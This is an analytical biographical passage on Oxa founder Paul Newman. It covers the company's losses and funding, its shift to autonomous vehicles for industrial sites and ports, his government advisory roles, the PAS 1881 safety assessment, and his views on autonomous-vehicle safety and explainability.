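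Endole's figures for 2024 show that Oxa had a turnover of £3.09 million, up from about £0.8 million the year before, and a staff of 390. The company lost £68.9 million, or about £22 for every pound of sales, according to City AM's *Autonomous vehicle firm Oxa taps BP, Nvidia in $103m funding round*. Oxa attributed the increase in its losses to software development and a large charge for its staff share scheme. Such a charge need not use up cash, so the bank balance is a better guide to spending. The balance fell by £45 million during 2024, to just under £30 million.

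At that rate the rest would have lasted about eight months. Oxa must have cut its spending or found other money in 2025, because it did not announce its next round until March 2026. It may have borrowed, since the register shows a new charge (a lender's claim on a company's assets) in November 2025.

The March 2026 round raised $103 million, including $50 million from the National Wealth Fund, a British state investor. The other investors were Nvidia's venture arm and three existing shareholders: IP Group, BP's venture arm and the Australian pension fund Hostplus. City AM put Oxa's likely value at around $500 million and noted that IP Group and Ocado had recently written down their stakes. Oxa called the round a "first close" and expected a second by the end of June. In November, the trade press was still reporting only the first.

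The date Newman became chief executive is uncertain. Oxa called him founder and chief technology officer in its March announcement, but he wrote in his 26 May essay that he had taken over as chief executive "a few months ago". He probably did so around March, unless the announcement used an old title. He explained that the technology had needed his "singular focus" when he founded the company. Now that he thought the technology and the business approach were right, he wanted to bring engineering, sales and partnerships together himself. He did not say why Jackson had left. The losses and write-downs may have played a part, but neither he nor the company has said so.

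### From public roads to industrial sites

The move away from cars began before Newman took charge. In a 2023 Autocar interview, *Leading autonomy firm shifts focus from self-driving cars*, Jackson said the first uses would typically be off public roads, followed by limited uses on them. Newman had told MPs much the same in 2022. He ranked possible markets by how hard they were to regulate, how hard they were to make safe, and how they affected a customer's running and capital costs, and he put a mine ahead of Kensington High Street. He was far less worried about the technical difficulty than about the regulation.

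In 2025 Oxa bought StreetDrone, which automated industrial vehicles, and agreed to put its software into an initial 100 cabless electric vehicles from the Australian company Applied EV, as Computer Weekly's *Oxa and Applied EV drive for first in industrial mobility automation* reported.

Newman's essay went further. He left public roads to "later", whereas Jackson had still expected to run shuttles on them. He also gave up the founding idea of selling only software, writing that Oxa would no longer rely on other companies to build a finished product around its contribution.

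The complete system has three parts. Oxa Ware is a kit of hardware that engineers bolt onto a customer's existing vehicles, Oxa Driver is the software that drives them, and Oxa Hub manages the fleet from the cloud. Oxa trains and checks the driving software for each site's own fixed routes, partly in simulation. Fixed routes suit the methods Newman developed at Oxford, which gained most from repeated drives along the same route, like those of a truck that shuttles between two gates all day.

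Newman also announced that Oxa's first complete product had a CE mark, and called such a product "certified safe". A manufacturer uses a CE mark to declare that its product meets European legal requirements, in some cases after an outside body has checked it. A customer needs the mark before using a machine in Europe, but it is much weaker evidence of safety than a record of driving without accidents.

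### How strong is the case for leaving the roads?

Newman gave several reasons for leaving the roads. Regulation was uncertain, costs were "astronomical", and customers could not tell what return they would get. Development took a long time, and the technology had to be sold through carmakers and their large suppliers, which have thin margins and plan years ahead. ZF is one of those suppliers, so he may have been writing partly from experience.

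Wayve's fundraising supports the point about cost. In February 2026 it raised $1.2 billion in a single round, more than three times what Oxa had raised in total. Even money on that scale has not always been enough. Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving company Argo AI in 2022 and, by Lofthouse's account, wrote off $3.6 billion.

His complaint about regulation is now somewhat weaker. Britain opened a legal route to driverless taxis in May 2026, but Popa found it still unused in September. Wayve's cars on Uber run under private hire licences, which require a human driver. In January, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, hoped to open a driverless taxi service in London from September, but the date depended on the government changing the rules, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026).

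Robotaxis are growing fast elsewhere. By early September 2026 Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to an Electrek headline in NewsNow's *Self-Driving Cars News*. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, appeared alongside Newman before the MPs in 2022 and told them that the real opportunity was on public roads, citing a government estimate of £40 billion by 2035. Investors seem to agree with Kendall, having valued Wayve at $8.6 billion, about 17 times City AM's figure for Oxa. Newman's argument is therefore more convincing as a judgement about what a company of Oxa's size can afford than as a forecast that robotaxis will fail.

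Industrial sites have advantages. Routes repeat, and the owner controls who enters. Off the highway, health and safety law often applies instead of road traffic law. Bryn Balcombe, Oxa's head of regulation, also gave Lofthouse an economic argument. The largest mining trucks carry 400 tonnes because a bigger load spreads the cost of the driver, estimated at $200,000 a year for each truck. Replacing one with ten smaller trucks would add about $1.8 million a year in drivers' pay. If the trucks drive themselves, that added cost disappears, and the smaller trucks may be cheaper to buy and run.

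But Oxa has competitors there. Balcombe himself pointed out that mines had used some autonomous systems for more than twenty years, and Komatsu and Caterpillar both sell driverless haul trucks, so Newman's description of industry as "poorly served in autonomy" does not seem to fit mining. In container ports, Oxa competes with specialists such as the Chinese company Westwell. Newman told the MPs that he had built his first autonomous system in 1995, for Australian ports and mines. Oxa's advantage would have to be that it can fit one system to many kinds of existing vehicle, and sales of £3 million in 2024 do not yet show that customers will pay for that on a large scale.

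### Shifft and the port of Jebel Ali

Oxa's largest test so far will be in Dubai. In August 2026, Oxa and the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, launched a joint venture called Shifft to put self-driving vehicles to work in ports and airports. Newman, Oxa's founder and chief executive, said Shifft would turn "ordinary work vehicles into a digital workforce".

Musa (2026) reported in *DP World to trial autonomous logistics at Dubai’s Jebel Ali Port* that the port operator DP World had become Shifft's first strategic partner in November. DP World runs more than 900 vehicles at Jebel Ali, the busiest seaport in the Middle East, to carry containers between terminals and move cargo between the quay cranes, storage stacks and gates. The partners will have to fit Oxa's system to these vehicles and manage their traffic around people and ordinary vehicles. If the trial works, DP World could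 extend the system to its network of 60 ports and terminals.

Shifft aims to launch its first "scalable commercial deployment" in Dubai by the end of 2027. Rebecca Marsden, who leads Oxa's commercial partnerships, would not give Musa a schedule for the first phase at Jebel Ali, although the first vehicles were "already on their way".

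## What public roles and honours has Newman held, and what does he say about safety?

From 2014 Newman advised the British government, and later the car industry, on self-driving vehicles. For nearly all of that time he also had a company that made software for such vehicles. His views on safety have changed little, and several also describe what his company sells.

### Honours

In 2014 the Royal Academy of Engineering and the IEEE, an international engineers' association, elected Newman a fellow. Both cited his "outstanding contributions to robot navigation", according to the Oxford Robotics Institute, a description that would include his work on SLAM. He was one of 59 new fellows of the Academy, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researcher elected to Royal Academy of Engineering*. Zenzic, a body that promotes self-driving technology in Britain, dates both fellowships to 2015,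 possibly confusing them with his fellowship of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which dates from that year.

The Royal Academy of Engineering gave Newman its Silver Medal in July 2019. The medal is for engineers with less than 22 years of full-time work whose personal contribution has led to commercial success. The announcement, *From fashion to noise control and autonomous vehicles*, also credits him with shaping the national strategy on self-driving vehicles and repeats the doubtful claim about the Deepwater Horizon spill.

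King Charles made Newman a CBE (Commander of the Order of the British Empire) in the 2023 Birthday Honours. The Gazette, the official public record, gives the citation as "For services to Technology and to Engineering".

### Advisory posts

Newman was one of seven founding members of the Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council, which first met in January 2014 to discuss autonomous vehicles. According to the DfT Science Advisory Council's *Annual Report January 2014* (2015), the council told officials to prepare what they would say after the first major accident, because the public's first reaction could hold the technology back. It also advised on a driverless-car project's prize fund, which grew from £10 million to £19 million. The council wanted small British firms to have a fair chance at the money, without large international companies dominating.

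Eight months later, Newman co-founded a small British firm in this field. The council's members had declared their conflicts of interest. The report attributes the advice to the whole council, so readers can't tell what Newman himself argued for.

He left in 2020 to join the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology, according to the Department for Transport's *Science Advisory Council Annual Report 2020* (2021). He had served about six years, though Zenzic gives five. His Oxford Robotics Institute profile still describes him as a member.

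Auto Futures' *Oxbotica Founder Paul Newman Appointed Member Of UK Prime Minister's Council* (6 May 2020) reported that Boris Johnson had appointed Newman to the Council for Science and Technology, the government's highest-level advisory body on those subjects. A government press release from April 2021, *New Co-Chair of the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology*, gave his Oxford posts but not Oxbotica, though members have to declare their business interests in a public register.

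The best clue to when Newman left is in the change log of the Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests*, which shows that officials removed entries for him and seven other "previous members" on 3 February 2025. His term may have ended somewhat earlier, since the log only records updates to the page.

In 2023 the Automotive Council, which brings together the car industry and the government, made Newman its first champion for connected and automated mobility. His job was to explain the industry's plans, promote Britain as a place to invest, and chair a forum of senior people from companies and government. The role was openly promotional, unlike his roles on the two science councils. He gave it up in his May 2026 essay, when Oxa turned to industrial sites. He wrote that he would still support companies working on public roads, but that they must be honest with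 the public and avoid "hyperbole".

### The 2015 code of practice

The clearest result of Newman's advice is the government's code of practice for testing self-driving vehicles, published in 2015 and updated in 2019. The University of Oxford says his group and Oxbotica had a "central advisory role" in it. The university quotes the transport department's chief scientific adviser, who wrote that Newman's work with the department on the code and a safety case had "heavily informed" its technical thinking.

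The adviser wrote this in 2018, in a letter supporting Newman for the Silver Medal, so he had a reason to be generous. He had joined the department only in 2015, the year the code came out, and may have heard some of the story second-hand. His letter is still good evidence that Newman took part, but it doesn't show which parts of the code are Newman's.

Newman also advised a House of Lords inquiry into self-driving vehicles in 2016, giving a seminar at the start and evidence later. The university's praise for this work comes from a committee member who also chaired the transport department's science council, where Newman sat. Few people in Britain were experts in the field, and most of those who could judge his advice had worked with him.

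The code requires a driver or operator who is ready to take back control, but that person can be outside the vehicle, as the trade magazine Highways reported. This allowed trips such as Oxbotica's 2022 journey in a vehicle with no seats.

### What the 2021 safety assessment covered

The code recommends that companies write a detailed safety case before a public trial. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In February 2020 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published *PAS 1881:2020 Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing*, which specifies what a safety case should contain. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a fast-track document that does not have the status of a full British Standard. Oxbotica was one of 16 organisations on the steering group for PAS 1881, along with universities, local councils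 and a rival, FiveAI.

Under PAS 1881, a company must show that it has made the risks to everyone affected by a trial "as low as reasonably practicable". This means taking every workable precaution except those whose cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

PAS 1881 deals with operational safety, such as the choice of route, the training of the safety driver and the plan for an incident. It does not cover how to assess system safety, which is whether the vehicle's hardware and software work properly and resist attack. Software that can't detect a cyclist against low sun, for example, is a system safety problem. For such problems, the specification relies on the results of separate assessments.

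In 2021 Oxbotica became the first company to have BSI assess its safety case against PAS 1881. The assessment was voluntary and part of Project Endeavour, a trial of self-driving cars in three cities. BSI's *Driving standards for autonomous vehicles with Project Endeavour* (2021) describes the first stage, a three-day remote audit in February to check whether Oxbotica met the main requirements and was ready for the second stage. In that stage, according to Oxbotica, the auditors visited its offices and watched the live trial in Birmingham.

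The result is decent evidence that Oxbotica had thought through the risks of its trials and was following its own procedures. It does not show how often the software makes mistakes, or whether the cars could drive safely unsupervised. Newman described PAS 1881 accurately to MPs in 2022, as a test of whether a business can be trusted to develop "unfinished products". Oxa's marketing is less precise. *Safety is our business* calls Oxa the "first and only" autonomy company in the world to have its safety case recognised by a global certification institute, without mentioning that the assessment was about trials.

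The assessors also had ties to the company. BSI was a partner in Project Endeavour and was using it to find out whether such assessments were feasible. TRL, a transport research company, acted as independent observer but was also a partner. One of its staff, Camilla Fowler, was the technical author of PAS 1881. She later became Oxbotica's head of safety assurance, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The audit was a first attempt by people who were still working out how to do it, and none of this suggests that it was lax.

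### Detecting before classifying

Newman gave his fullest public account of safety to the House of Commons Transport Committee on 26 October 2022, alongside Alex Kendall of Wayve. His public statements on safety are about vehicles and robots, not the risks of advanced AI in general.

The chair asked how Oxbotica's vehicles would deal with pedestrians and ordinary cars. According to the Transport Committee's transcript, Newman replied that a vehicle should first establish that something is there, without trying to name it. It should then work out whether and how the thing is moving, and predict where it will go. The vehicle needs to know only later whether the thing is a cyclist, a horse or a tank. Meanwhile, it should drive so that it can cope if the thing does something unexpected.

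The reason for this order is that a classifier can only choose among the categories its developers gave it, and roads contain things that fit none of them. Suppose a vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) it needs 30 metres to stop, and at 10 metres per second it needs 15. If something is moving near the kerb, the vehicle must have slowed to roughly 10 metres per second by the time it is 20 metres away. This calculation uses the object's position and movement, but not its category.

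In Newman's view, the layers also let engineers replace the technology in one of them when something better comes along, without redesigning the rest.

A vehicle that treats every object as unknown would be slow and irritating to follow, because it would have to brake for plastic bags. It also needs to identify objects to predict their movements well. A system that registers only a large stationary object cannot distinguish a parked bus from one about to pull out. Newman kept classification in his design for this reason, and his argument is about what the vehicle should rely on when classification fails.

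### Self-reliance and infrastructure

Newman told the MPs that vehicles have to be self-reliant to be safe. A vehicle should be able to assess whether it can handle its situation, and if it can't, it should get itself into a safe state, for example by stopping, and report why. It needs a connection to receive instructions, but the computing should happen on board so that the vehicle stays safe if the phone masts go down. Any connection also gives attackers a way in. Newman thought companies should borrow security methods from banking and know who had written their software and where their training data came from.

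He had objected to special road infrastructure in earlier evidence to the same committee, which Ingenia quoted in 2015. He called building electronic systems for such vehicles "a monumentally bad idea", because Britain already had the infrastructure and it was called "the roads". He also feared that the country would end up "building runways for other people's planes to land on".

Roadside equipment could still help in some places, such as a blind junction where a camera can see a cyclist whom the car can't. Newman's argument is compatible with using such a camera as an extra, as long as the vehicle is still safe when the camera breaks. Kendall agreed on this point, and said Wayve's cars used ordinary sat-nav maps and had to cope when these were wrong.

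Driving without relying on infrastructure matters most on public roads, where no company controls the surroundings. The owner of a port can install and maintain beacons, so Oxa's independence from infrastructure is less valuable to its present customers as a safety feature, though it may still save them money.

### Who should check the vehicles

Newman wanted an independent body to see the vehicles' data for as long as they were in use. If a vehicle came too close to something, the body could ask the company how it was addressing the problem and make it prove that the fix worked.

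One reason to study near misses is that they are much more common than crashes, so a regulator can learn from them long before it has enough crashes to count. If careful human drivers had one serious crash per million miles (an invented figure), a self-driving fleet with the same crash rate would have an e^(−m) chance of driving *m* million miles without one. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is 3, so a company would need about three million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its vehicles were safer than those drivers.

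Companies could also learn from incidents. Newman imagined one in Copenhagen leading to better driving in Cape Town 12 hours later, and thought companies might be morally obliged to share such lessons. Newman, who failed his own driving test five times, argued that unlike a new human driver, who has no experience, a new vehicle could start with everyone's. ITS International reported that he later told an audience of insurers this was the "knockout" reason for autonomy.

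The same mechanism could send a bad update to every vehicle in the world overnight. Each update also makes it less clear how much the miles driven with the old software still count as evidence of safety. Newman told the MPs that the technology for checking such rapid changes still had to be invented.

He therefore wanted companies to start with the simplest sites and routes and move to harder ones only as the evidence built up. He doubted that private cars should come first, because no city had ever asked him for more vehicles with one person in them.

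Kendall wanted a law in time for 2025 and warned that without one, less careful companies might put unsafe vehicles on the road. Newman also urged the MPs to pass one, but expected only a gradual start.

### Explanations or a driving record

When Ruth Cadbury, an MP on the committee, asked whether vehicles could take over human decisions, the two men gave different grounds for trusting them. Kendall pointed to performance. He said Wayve's system scanned all round the car more than 20 times a second without lapses in attention, and that the company would not deploy it unless it was at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. He also described a car near Highbury Corner in London that had slowed to let a bus out after the bus driver waved an arm.

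Newman answered that the vehicle could "unequivocally" make such decisions, and that the real question was whether people could trust its reasons. He said that after an incident, the company should be able to explain why the vehicle drove as it did. If the reasons were bad, the company should change the system and prove that the change worked. He called explainability a foundation of trust.

Newman had a commercial interest in a rule requiring explanations. It would suit a company whose software had separate parts with known jobs, and could be harder for Wayve to meet. He was open about this interest, saying of the proposed checks on vehicles in use, "We love that because it is something we can design against and deliver." Oxa now markets explainability as one of three main features of its software, and promises in *Self-driving vehicle technology for industrial autonomy* that every AI decision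 "can be traced to our design decisions".

That promise goes further than a layered design can guarantee. Suppose a vehicle hits a pedestrian. With separate stages, an investigator can find from the records, for example, that the detection stage never reported anyone there, so the engineers know which part to repair. But if that stage is a neural network, the records don't show why it missed the pedestrian. Newman's recent research at Oxford uses features from large pre-trained networks, which raise the same difficulty.

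End-to-end learning, which Wayve is known for, trains one model to turn sensor data into driving actions, so there may be no separate detection stage to inspect. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, engineers can replay the recording with the pedestrian edited out and see whether the car acts differently. This shows what the action depended on, but only for the changes they think to try. They can also train the model to output what it has detected along with its driving actions, but that output may be accurate without being what caused the car to brake.

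Supporters of end-to-end learning can reply that an explanation doesn't help someone the car has already hit, and that a system that drives better is worth having even if it is harder to explain. They can also point to Kendall's bus, since designers who divide driving into stages have to decide what information each stage passes on and may leave out details such as a waving arm.

Newman's best answer is that a regulator has to decide on a system when it first goes into service, before it has a driving record. A good record would be strong evidence, but without one the regulator needs an argument about how the system works.

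### Newman's 2026 position on end-to-end learning

In his May 2026 essay, Newman wrote that Oxa's software learns from data but keeps explicit reasoning, so engineers can set up the special behaviours that industrial customers often want. He urged readers to reject the idea that "It's either rules or end-to-end". Hand-written rules can't cover every situation, and training a single model for each site's peculiarities could be very expensive. He argued that to get a safety certificate, a company must give a watertight account of how the task, vehicle, sensors, computers and AI fit together.

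This is consistent with his description of Oxbotica's system to the MPs in 2022 as a "smorgasbord" of technologies that included machine learning. It is also a reasonable position for a company that serves ports, because a port operator may want vehicles to give way to a particular crane, and that rule is easier to write down than to teach by example. The argument is weaker for city streets, where the main difficulty is the variety of situations and learning from a lot of driving is more useful.

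The driving done so far does not show which approach is safer. Kendall admitted in 2022 that Wayve's cars could not yet handle every situation alone and would need a safety operator for a couple of years. Wayve's London taxis still carry drivers because their licences require it, so the drivers' presence is poor evidence of what the software could do alone.

Oxa's record on public roads is short. Its customer carried 20,000 passengers in 2025. Even if each had ridden alone for five miles, the total would be 100,000 miles, a thirtieth of the distance needed in the example above. Newman gives no accident rate for Oxa's vehicles in his essay, and neither he nor Kendall gave the MPs a rate for their companies' vehicles.
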